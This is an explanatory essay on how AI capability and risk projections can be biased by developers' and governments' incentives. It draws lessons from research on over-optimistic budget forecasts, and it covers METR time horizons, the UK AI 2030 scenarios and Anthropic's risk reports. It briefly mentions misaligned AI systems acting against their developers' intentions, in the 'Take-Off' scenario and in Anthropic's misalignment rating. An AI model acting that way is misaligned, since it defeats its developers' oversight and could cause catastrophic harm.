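# Protecting AI Capability and Risk Projections from Developer and Political Pressure

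## AI projections and the interests of those who make them

An AI projection is a published estimate of what artificial intelligence systems can do, or of the harm they may cause, now or by some future date. AI companies, testing organisations, government offices and independent researchers all publish such estimates. Ministers, investors and regulators rely on them much as they rely on forecasts of economic growth. Many of the people who make the estimates stand to gain or lose from the results.

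A capability projection is an estimate of what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a given date. A risk projection is an estimate of how likely or severe harm from AI systems is, now or in the future. The two are related, since a model that cannot find flaws in software cannot help a criminal find them. But someone can distort one and not the other. For example, a company may describe a model's abilities accurately and still understate the chance that anyone will misuse them.

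### A capability projection: METR's time horizon

One of the most widely shared capability projections comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR hires experienced professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and sets the length of each task to the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits the curve p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds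 at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the time horizon of the leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

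People easily misread an AI agent's time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human, and agents usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. The chart of these horizons does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, but company chiefs have changed strategy because of it, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

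### A risk projection: the AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published its AI scenarios in June 2026. One of its key findings is that, without government intervention, AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm. The office attached no probability to this projection and treated the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of the work.

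For an earlier set of scenarios, developed in 2023, the office picked five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Analysts discarded incoherent ones until 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely. The 2026 edition uses six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, loss of jobs and global cooperation. Its five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them and misaligned systems, which do not act as intended, pose severe risks. "Open Frontier", "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" fall between these two.

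Departments across the British government use the scenarios to test their policies. The office insists that the scenarios are not predictions. This protects them from one kind of political pressure, because they contain no forecast figures for a minister to try to change, but it also means that nobody can later measure how wrong they were. The warning about a world without government intervention is partly a result of the design, since the scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can try policies against them.

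### Who makes projections and who acts on them

Developers estimate the abilities and dangers of their own models, usually when they release them. Outside evaluators, which test models or review developers' claims, publish their own estimates. METR, the evaluator mentioned most often, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models. Expert panels write surveys such as the International AI Safety Report, whose authors include nominees of 30 governments. Independent forecasters estimate when AI will reach particular milestones. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that would lead a company to dismiss its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. Company leaders make projections in essays and interviews, often less methodically.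 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

Safety, regulatory and investment decisions depend on estimates of AI capability and growth. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, and Anthropic included the judgement in the document that accompanied the release. Developers' safety policies require extra safeguards when a capability estimate crosses a threshold. The European Union's AI Act similarly places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Investors decide on data centres years before the revenue arrives, and electricity planners have to look just as far ahead. In 2025, the International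 Energy Agency expected data centres' electricity consumption to roughly double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours.

### Four distortions

Overstating capability attracts money because investors and customers pay partly for what they expect the next model to do. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) describes the criticism that the growth in AI investment is a bubble driven mostly by industry hype, and the reply that test scores and revenues show real progress. Claims about capability can also attract public money. The report quotes Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, who told the EU's 2025 budget conference that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. There is no evidence that she distorted an estimate. But "approach human reasoning" doesn't specify a test, so events in 2026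 could neither confirm nor refute the claim, and claims that vague are easy to exaggerate.

A developer that understates its model's capability may stay under a threshold. The AI Act lets a company argue that a model over the computing limit poses no systemic risk, which gives the company a reason to prefer a modest estimate of what the model can do. Developers do not always act on this incentive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in its own policy to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

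Understating risk lets a developer release sooner, which matters when rivals are close behind, and gives it an argument against new rules. The Government Office for Science describes American policy as having moved from putting safety first to putting growth first with few rules, and low risk estimates would also suit officials with such a policy. Developers have the most opportunity to understate risk in their own risk reports, since the company that writes the assessment also decides on the release.

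A more varied set of groups benefits from overstating risk. Campaigners may use a high estimate to win restrictive rules, and research groups that depend on donations may use one to raise money. Forecasters also gain readers from frightening forecasts. People can promote their views without altering a figure. The Star describes techno-optimists who cite METR's chart as proof that machines with general human skill are close, and worriers who cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe.

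A single developer may want its capabilities to look large to investors and small to regulators, which makes "over-optimism" ambiguous for AI. In a budget forecast, it means predicting more growth or a smaller deficit than occurs. In an AI projection, it could mean overstating capability or understating risk, so a critic has to specify which.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Large developers are also among those who warn of danger, and some people think they do it for profit. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and George Stigler wrote the classic account of the idea in 1971. Applied to AI, the argument is that strict rules impose costs on every developer that rich companies can absorb and small ones cannot, so rich companies gain by frightening legislators into passing them.

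The charge that AI companies exaggerate risks to win favourable regulation became prominent in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of using exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Hassabis disagreed, and said governments should start discussing very powerful systems before they exist. Two years later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law his company had supported exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million.

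That exemption is a good answer to the claim that the law would crush start-ups. It is a weaker answer to worries about firms just over the line, or about developers who give their models away and earn little from them. The critics had interests too. Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download, and Sacks came from venture capital. But the dispute is about motive, which does not settle whether the estimate is right. A company could try to exaggerate a danger for gain and still, by luck, state it correctly. The only way to show whether the estimate is too high is to compare it with evidence the company does not control.

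### Bias, honest error and lack of knowledge

Forecast error and forecast bias are both defined without reference to motive. Error is the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster has some. Bias is an average error that differs from zero, which means the forecasts are too high or too low on average.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. As the title indicates, she had underestimated before. If the pattern continued, her forecasts would be biased in the statistical sense, but she had no evident reason to want low numbers and published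 the correction herself. Repeated errors in one direction are grounds for suspecting pressure only if they also line up with what the forecaster stood to gain.

Lack of knowledge is a different problem, because it leaves even the outcome in doubt. The 95% confidence interval on Cotra's 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. In June METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5 with its test tasks, and by November Kinniment,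 Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

The trend in time horizons is better supported than their level. If the February value were 5.3 hours, the doubling time since March 2024 would be about 3.6 months; if it were 66 hours, it would be about 2.3 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

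A measure can also be biased without anyone intending it, because tasks that a computer can mark are easier to turn into tests, and AI systems do best on those tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google released on work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference to a shortage of real-world data and explicitly not to dishonesty among forecasters. His comparison depends on figures that the two developers chose to publish, but an outside test is consistent with his finding. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The gap may be closing, as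 Newsroom America reports that on one judgement-heavy task, the design of new AI tests, the newest models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

### Why budget forecasts are a useful comparison

Governments have faced a similar problem for much longer. An independent fiscal institution is a public body, separate from the finance ministry, that makes or checks budget forecasts without political direction. The Netherlands has had the CPB since 1945, the US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, and Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. Belgium has the Federal Planning Bureau (FPB). Dozens of other countries followed, many after their ministries' own forecasts had shown an optimistic bias, which economists have measured.

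An AI developer is in a similar position to the finance minister. A minister who forecasts more growth can promise lower taxes or more spending without showing a larger deficit, just as a developer who reports less danger can release a model now. In both cases outsiders know less, because the ministry and the developer see the tax receipts and the models before anyone else does. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on past trends and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

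Projections also can't be checked until late. A deficit forecast can be compared with the actual deficit only after the budget year ends, and by then the minister has spent the money and may have left office. AI risk projections can be even harder to check, because the absence of a catastrophe does not prove that its probability was small.

AI projections differ from budget forecasts in two ways. A budget forecast can be checked against a deficit figure that statistical offices eventually publish and most people accept, while a model's measured ability may be a range from 5 to 66 hours. A finance ministry also usually gains from good news, so a suspicious reader knows which way to correct its forecasts, whereas an AI developer can gain by erring in either direction.

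## How governments have bent their budget forecasts

A finance minister can usually make a forecast deficit look smaller by raising the growth assumption behind it. Ministries assume a rate of economic growth, estimate the taxes that an economy of that size would pay, and subtract planned spending. They repeat this for two or three further years and compare the results with the legal limit. A change to the growth assumption therefore alters every figure that follows.

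Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found that for every percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a percent of GDP. A government that assumes two extra points of growth can therefore hide a deficit of about 1% of GDP.

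Jonung and Larch (2004), in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, explain how the hidden deficit later becomes a real one. Ministers set spending to match the revenue they expect. When growth is lower than forecast, tax receipts fall automatically. But growth statistics arrive late and parliaments act slowly, so spending stays close to the plan and the government borrows the difference.

A government can also admit to a large deficit now and promise that it will soon shrink. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. Frankel argues that this forecast did much to persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

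Such promises are more useful to a government where a legal limit applies. The EU's Stability and Growth Pact caps deficits at 3% of GDP, and countries that use the euro face reprimands, and in theory fines, if they exceed the cap. A government over the cap has a reason to forecast a deficit below it. If the deficit turns out higher than forecast, the minister can blame a weak economy. Some rules account for weak economies by limiting the structural deficit, which excludes the effects of booms and recessions. Frankel doubts that this helps if politicians decide which part of a deficit is structural, because nobody can prove what an unbiased growth forecast would have been.

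### Forecast error and the test for bias

Economists write the budget balance as a share of GDP, with a deficit as a negative number. A positive forecast error (forecast balance − actual balance) therefore means the forecast was too optimistic. Some authors subtract the forecast from the actual balance instead, so readers have to check the sign before comparing studies.

A hypothetical country has a deficit of 3.8% of GDP. Its officials expect growth of 1% next year, which would leave the deficit unchanged, but the minister assumes 3%. By Frankel's estimate, the two extra points of growth lower the forecast deficit by about one point, to 2.8%, which puts the country back under the limit in the forecast. The economy then grows by 1% and the deficit stays at 3.8%, so the forecast error is −2.8 − (−3.8) = +1.0.

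One such error proves little. To test for bias, Jonung and Larch collect the errors of many years and fit

error in year t = α + ε_t

where α is the average error and ε_t is the random part. They then ask whether α differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This amounts to dividing the average error by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of years.

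Suppose the invented country's errors over five years are 1.0, 1.6, 0.8, −0.1 and 1.7. The average is 1.0, the standard error is about 0.32, and the ratio of the two is about 3.1. With five observations the ratio must exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test detects a bias. If a surprise boom had made the fourth year's error −1.6, the average would be 0.7 and the ratio about 1.2. The test would then not detect a bias, even though the minister had behaved in the same way.

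Real series are often not much longer. Mühleisen, Danninger and colleagues (2005) often had fewer than ten comparable years per country in their study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *How Do Canadian Budget Forecasts Compare with Those of Other Industrial Countries?*, and warned that this weakened their tests. Researchers get around this by pooling data from many countries.

### The size of the bias

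Frankel's 33 countries are 26 European ones plus the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, expanded the data and kept the 24 countries with at least ten years of forecasts, 17 of them European. In both studies the average error is positive and larger for forecasts made further ahead.

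| Years ahead | Balance, 33 countries, % of GDP (Frankel) | Growth rate, 33 countries, points (Frankel) | Balance, 24 countries, % of GDP (Frankel and Schreger) | Balance, 17 European countries, % of GDP (Frankel and Schreger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Errors naturally get larger as forecasts reach further ahead, but bias does not have to. Frankel thinks the bias grows because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. American and British forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of those countries' average deficits. Both governments were in effect repeatedly forecasting that their deficits would disappear, which did not happen.

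Some countries were exceptions to these averages. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic about their budgets, and Chile, whose government has to use independent experts' forecasts, had no optimistic bias.

Growth forecasts explain only part of the optimism. At three years, the 1.8-point growth error, halved, accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points of bias in the budget balance. Frankel suggests innocent explanations for the rest. A forecast may record what the government intends to spend, and political pressure may then push spending higher. Officials may even expect this and still publish the lower figure, hoping that an ambitious target will hold spending down.

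### Governments already over the limit

Frankel and Schreger asked whether the 3% deficit limit itself distorts forecasts. From 1999 on, their European figures come mostly from the programmes that EU members must send to the European Commission every year. For most countries the data run to 2011. They had 243 forecasts made one year ahead and 210 made two years ahead.

They found that for each percentage point of GDP in a budget deficit, governments forecast removing about 0.47 points within a year but removed about 0.17, little more than a third as much. Governments with surpluses did not similarly forecast that their surpluses would shrink the next year.

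Between 1999 and 2007, euro-area governments only once forecast a deficit above the 3% limit two years ahead. Actual deficits above the limit were not so rare. These governments forecast breaches less often than European countries outside the euro did, but breached the limit more often.

To measure the extra optimism, Frankel and Schreger estimated

error = β0 + year effect + β1·gap + β2·balance + β3·over + β4·euro + β5·(euro × gap) + β6·(euro × over) + ε

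"Gap" is how far the economy's output is above its trend, "balance" is the current budget balance, "over" equals 1 if the latest deficit exceeded 3%, and "euro" equals 1 for euro members. The year effects control for shocks that hit every country at once. β6 is the coefficient of interest. It measures the additional error of a government that is both in the euro and over the limit, compared with a government outside the euro with a similar deficit.

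β6 came out at about 1.8% of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 2.2% for two. Euro membership alone made no significant difference, so the additional bias belongs to governments that the limit was actually squeezing.

These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.7 and 1.0 points. They also weaken under one reasonable change. When Frankel and Schreger allowed the size of the deficit to have a separate effect in the euro area, the effect of the breach fell to 0.2 points at one year and was no longer significant at either horizon. Large deficits and breaches nearly always occur together, so the regression cannot easily separate their effects. It is good evidence that euro governments with large deficits were unusually optimistic, but weaker evidence of a jump at exactly 3%. The near-absence of forecasts above 3% is better evidence for the jump.

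The financial crisis is another complication, because it hit several euro countries especially hard and the year effects remove only its average impact. But the link between large deficits and optimistic forecasts in the euro area also holds for 1999–2007, before the worst of the crisis.

Frankel's earlier paper examined governments in the five years before they joined the euro. Their growth forecasts were too high, but their budget forecasts showed no optimistic bias. Admission depended on the deficits they reported for past years, so an optimistic forecast would not have got them in. Once they were members, a forecast of future improvement could give them more time. AI developers are more like the members, because their own estimates help to decide whether a threshold in a safety policy applies to them.

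### National rules and rival forecasts

Some euro countries had their own budget rules, and Frankel and Schreger tested whether these reduced or worsened the bias in budget forecasts. They thought either was possible, because a government that enforces its own rule judges its own compliance, but national law may bind it more firmly than an agreement with other governments.

Frankel and Schreger built an index of the strength of budget-balance rules, from 0 to 1. They used the European Commission's scores for 107 national rules, which covered such things as each rule's legal basis, the independence of whoever monitors it and its visibility in the media. Britain's "golden rule", which from 1997 to 2008 allowed borrowing only for investment, scored highest, at 1. Across all countries, stronger rules had no significant effect on forecast errors, but among euro governments over the 3% deficit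 limit they were associated with much smaller errors. The estimates suggest that a euro government over the limit with a rule as strong as Britain's would be no more optimistic in its forecasts than a government outside the euro with a deficit below 3%.

Britain's record does not fit this well. Britain has the highest-scoring rule, but it is also one of the two countries whose three-year forecasts Frankel found too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. The regressions cover only forecasts one and two years ahead, and the 2008 crash enlarged the British errors. Even so, a rule can score well while the forecasts it depends on are wrong.

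Frankel and Schreger found a similar result for independent fiscal institutions that publish their own forecasts of the budget balance. Among euro governments over the limit, those with such an institution had an average error smaller by 2.7% of GDP at one year and 2.8% at two. They report that no EU country legally required its government to use the independent figures, although Austria's had to justify departures in public. Jonung and Larch, however, describe Belgium's arrangement as a formal obligation. If the effect is real, it comes largely from having a rival forecast that journalists and opposition parties can compare with the minister's.

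The size of this effect is doubtful for several reasons. The Commission's database gave the year each institution began but not how its tasks had changed, so Frankel and Schreger assumed the tasks had stayed the same. Outside the euro, independent forecasts were associated with larger two-year errors among countries with deficits above 3% of GDP, which Frankel and Schreger could not explain. They also concede that causation may run the other way, since countries that care about honest forecasts may be the ones that create independent institutions.

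### Moving the forecast out of the ministry

Jonung and Larch had already proposed a more drastic remedy. They examined the growth forecasts behind the budgets of the four largest EU economies from 1987 to 2004. Forecasts for the year ahead were too high by an average of 0.76 percentage points in Italy, 0.61 in Germany and 0.42 in France, and all three errors were statistically significant. Britain's average error was close to zero, at −0.04 points.

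Overestimating growth by half a point every year adds up. Jonung and Larch estimate that the bias added 0.2–0.3% of GDP to the annual deficit in Germany and Italy and about 0.1% in France. From the early 1990s it added more than two points to the ratio of debt to GDP in both Germany and Italy. SUERF's later *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, which covers EU countries from 1998 to 2019, also describes a sizeable cost that accumulates.

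Jonung and Larch's working hypothesis is that a rosy forecast lets ministers look successful, put off tax rises and appear to keep election promises. They therefore recommend an authority, independent of the finance ministry, whose forecasts would be the only ones the law allowed in the budget. Its head would be appointed on merit and could lose salary for large or systematic errors. They suggest judging the authority over about five years rather than year by year.

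In support, they cite three countries that already based budgets on outside forecasts. The average errors were 0.30 points for the FPB in Belgium, −0.18 for the CPB in the Netherlands and −0.10 for WIFO in Austria. None differed significantly from zero, but the test is weak with so few years, and Belgium's figure is not far below the French ministry's.

They also suggest that the European Commission, where both of them worked, could produce the forecasts. In *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, a commentary on their paper, Martin (2013) accepts that official growth forecasts are too optimistic but objects that the paper covers only four countries. He also thinks it overstates how much better the Commission's forecasts are, except in Germany, where the official forecasts missed by 0.95 points on average and the Commission's by 0.24.

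Before 2010 the British Treasury wrote the forecasts and the chancellor (the finance minister) signed them off. The Treasury's growth forecasts were unbiased, which seems to weaken the case for independence. However, the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* describes the Treasury's forecasts as consistently over-optimistic, and Frankel's figure of 3% of GDP also suggests over-optimism. Mühleisen and colleagues found the reverse for 1995–2003, when British budgets underestimated the balance by about 0.5% of GDP on average, but they had only six forecasts.

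The results conflict less than they seem to, because Jonung and Larch tested forecasts of growth one year ahead, in a period that ended before the financial crisis, while Frankel's figure is for the budget balance three years ahead and includes the crisis. In an extreme case reported by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, the Treasury forecast in March 2005 that borrowing in 2009–10 would be 1.5% of GDP, and it turned out to be 10.2%. Political pressure did not cause most of that error, since hardly anyone foresaw the crash. By December 2009 the Treasury had overcorrected and was forecasting 12.6% for the same year. The British record suggests that a ministry may forecast next year honestly and still be too optimistic about the later years in which it has promised to improve the public finances.

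### Deliberate caution in Canada

Canadian forecasters made the opposite error for a decade. In the mid-1990s, after years of deficits, the federal government promised a budget in "balance or better" every year and built safety margins into its plans. Until 1998 it deliberately assumed weaker growth and higher interest rates than the average private forecaster did. It also set aside a contingency reserve, typically C$3 billion a year.

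Mühleisen and colleagues compared Canada's budgets for 1995–2003 with those of ten other rich countries. On average, Canada underestimated its budget balance by 1.1% of GDP, the largest cautious error in the group. Growth was about half a percentage point higher than forecast. Neither the growth nor the inflation forecasts showed statistically significant bias on their own, but both erred in the same direction, and the forecasts of nominal GDP, which combines the two, did show significant bias. Checking one assumption at a time can miss this kind of bias.

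The surpluses were much larger than the margins the government had announced. According to IRPP's *Accountability and federalism in the era of federal surpluses*, eight consecutive surpluses totalled C$62.9 billion, an average of just under C$8 billion a year. If the forecasts had been accurate, the average would have equalled the C$3 billion reserve. The economist Tim O'Neill, who reviewed the forecasts for the finance minister in 2005, traced the difference to the ban on deficits. As the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives describes his findings, forecasters had added a buffer of "implicit prudence" on top of the official one.

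There is a good case for what they did. A government that promises never to run a deficit suffers heavy political damage from even a small one and almost none from a surplus. The IMF study called cautious budgeting a rational response to this. Canada also had to convince lenders that it had changed its ways. Federal debt fell from 68.4% of GDP in 1995–96 to 38.3% in 2004–05.

Canada's budget forecasts left the public and parliament unaware of how much money there was to debate. In November 2004 the government showed a surplus of about C$29.5 billion available for new measures over six years. Three months later its budget contained C$41.8 billion of new measures, a witness told the finance committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2005). Department of Finance Canada's *Concerns Over Transparency in Federal Fiscal Planning* (2006) reports complaints that governments spent large unplanned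 sums at the end of the year, which left parliament little chance to debate them. That document came from a new government criticising its predecessor, but the surpluses are not in dispute.

Canada's caution did not protect it from deficits indefinitely either. Joyce, in *Prudent Budgeting and Budgetary Process Effectiveness in Canada's Federal Government*, says the margin in the 2008 budget was clearly too small to prevent a return to deficit, and thinks that reliable protection would now require unrealistically large margins. A hidden margin is also a form of bias, because it lets officials' assumptions determine how much risk to take and what to do with any money left over, which are choices that belong to parliament.

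### Manipulation or shared error

These studies infer political pressure from patterns in forecast errors. None of them observed a minister changing a forecast, and some of the patterns have an innocent explanation.

Political bias is hardest to tell from honest error during a boom. Frankel and Schreger found that when a European economy's output was 1% above trend, the budget forecast was too optimistic by 0.6% of GDP one year ahead, 1.4% two years ahead and 1.9% three years ahead. A minister who wants to spend may pretend that a boom will last, but private forecasters and central banks also struggle to tell a boom from lasting growth.

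Part of the result may also come from the method. Frankel and Schreger estimate the trend with a statistical filter that uses later data. If output falls after a good year, the filter lowers the trend and the good year looks more like a boom, so forecasts made in "booms" will tend to look too optimistic in hindsight. They acknowledge this and report that the results generally hold when they use recent growth instead of the filter.

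Frankel also found that forecasts were too optimistic in slumps, when governments expected a quick recovery. Uncertainty alone does not explain why governments would expect booms to last but slumps to end quickly. This looks like wishful thinking, though officials can sincerely believe their forecasts.

The evidence for manipulation is stronger where the bias follows the incentive. Euro governments were most optimistic when they were at risk of a breach, and candidates for the euro did not bend budget forecasts when doing so would have gained them nothing. Frankel and Schreger also cite work by Brück and Stephan, who concluded that euro governments had manipulated deficit forecasts before elections. In Canada, forecasters underestimated deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then began to overestimate them once the government had staked its reputation on avoiding a deficit. But Canada's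 economy improved at about the same time, and its strength repeatedly surprised private forecasters too, so politics cannot account for the whole reversal.

British forecasts since 2010 show that bias can persist even when ministers don't make the forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *The performance of past OBR economic and fiscal forecasts* compares its first growth forecasts, from June 2010, with the Bank of England's, and both were too high by similar amounts. The OBR also overestimated productivity growth so persistently that it cut its forecasts in 2017 and again in 2025, according to the Institute for Government.

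## How AI estimates can be bent

A finance minister can bend a budget through its growth assumption, but an AI developer makes more choices before it publishes an estimate: what to measure, which tasks and models to include, how to word the result, where to set the threshold and what to keep confidential. Each choice can shift the estimate without anyone reporting a false figure. Most of the public evidence about these choices concerns Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and has let METR compare them with internal data. This does not show that Anthropic biases its estimates more than developers that disclose less.

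### The choice of measure

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic depend on what is measured. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years earlier, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagree.

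Employees' own estimates vary as widely. One figure from Anthropic was a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that AI helps as much as working four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, and calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. For the same month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

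The last two figures can both be right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster, and the other half is waiting for a training run, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. A developer could quote 12 to investors and 2 to regulators without lying, so readers need to know why it chose each measure. Anthropic at least printed its warning beside the code figure.

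### The choice of tasks and models

Anthropic measures the speed of its progress with its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that gains on the clear-cut tasks that benchmarks favour may not carry over to messier work, so the index may overstate progress. The index understates progress if many of its benchmarks are saturated, meaning that models already answer nearly everything correctly and have little room to score higher. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, and the company had become less sure of its conclusions about automated research.

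An estimate also depends on which models it includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares several estimates of how much faster Anthropic's progress had become. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In September, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the figure at 1.5 or more, and the one for a smaller Haiku model at about 1.7. Adding recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. Someone with only the released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Outsiders normally have only the released models, so a developer that doesn't mention the others leaves them with the lower estimate.

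### Staff surveys

Once a developer's tests saturate, it may ask its employees what its models can do. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

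In May METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was a problem. METR also had reason to distrust such answers because it had found in a 2025 trial that experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster.

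The sample size alone is a serious limit. Even if the 16 people had been drawn at random from the staff and had all answered that the model could not do a researcher's job, up to 17% of employees could still think it could, at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17). Colleagues who work on the same projects and talk to each other are not a random draw, so the real uncertainty is larger.

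METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Using 15 answers instead of 16 would raise the limit only from 17% to 18%. The mistake favoured the reassuring conclusion, but one clerical error is weak evidence of intent.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and measures that would give earlier warning. It also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

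### The wording of a rating

Anthropic summarises its risks in phrases such as "very low" and "low". In August it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions where the damage could be catastrophic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage of the report led with this change. The direction of such changes can be hard to follow. The site ai.rud.is describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but METR's May review gives Anthropic's February conclusion as "very low".

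A developer can also get a rating wrong because it misunderstands its own systems. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. It had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and it retroactively revised that report's assessment of the less novel chemical and biological weapons. That assessment was too favourable, but a developer deliberately slanting its estimates would have had little reason to publish the correction.

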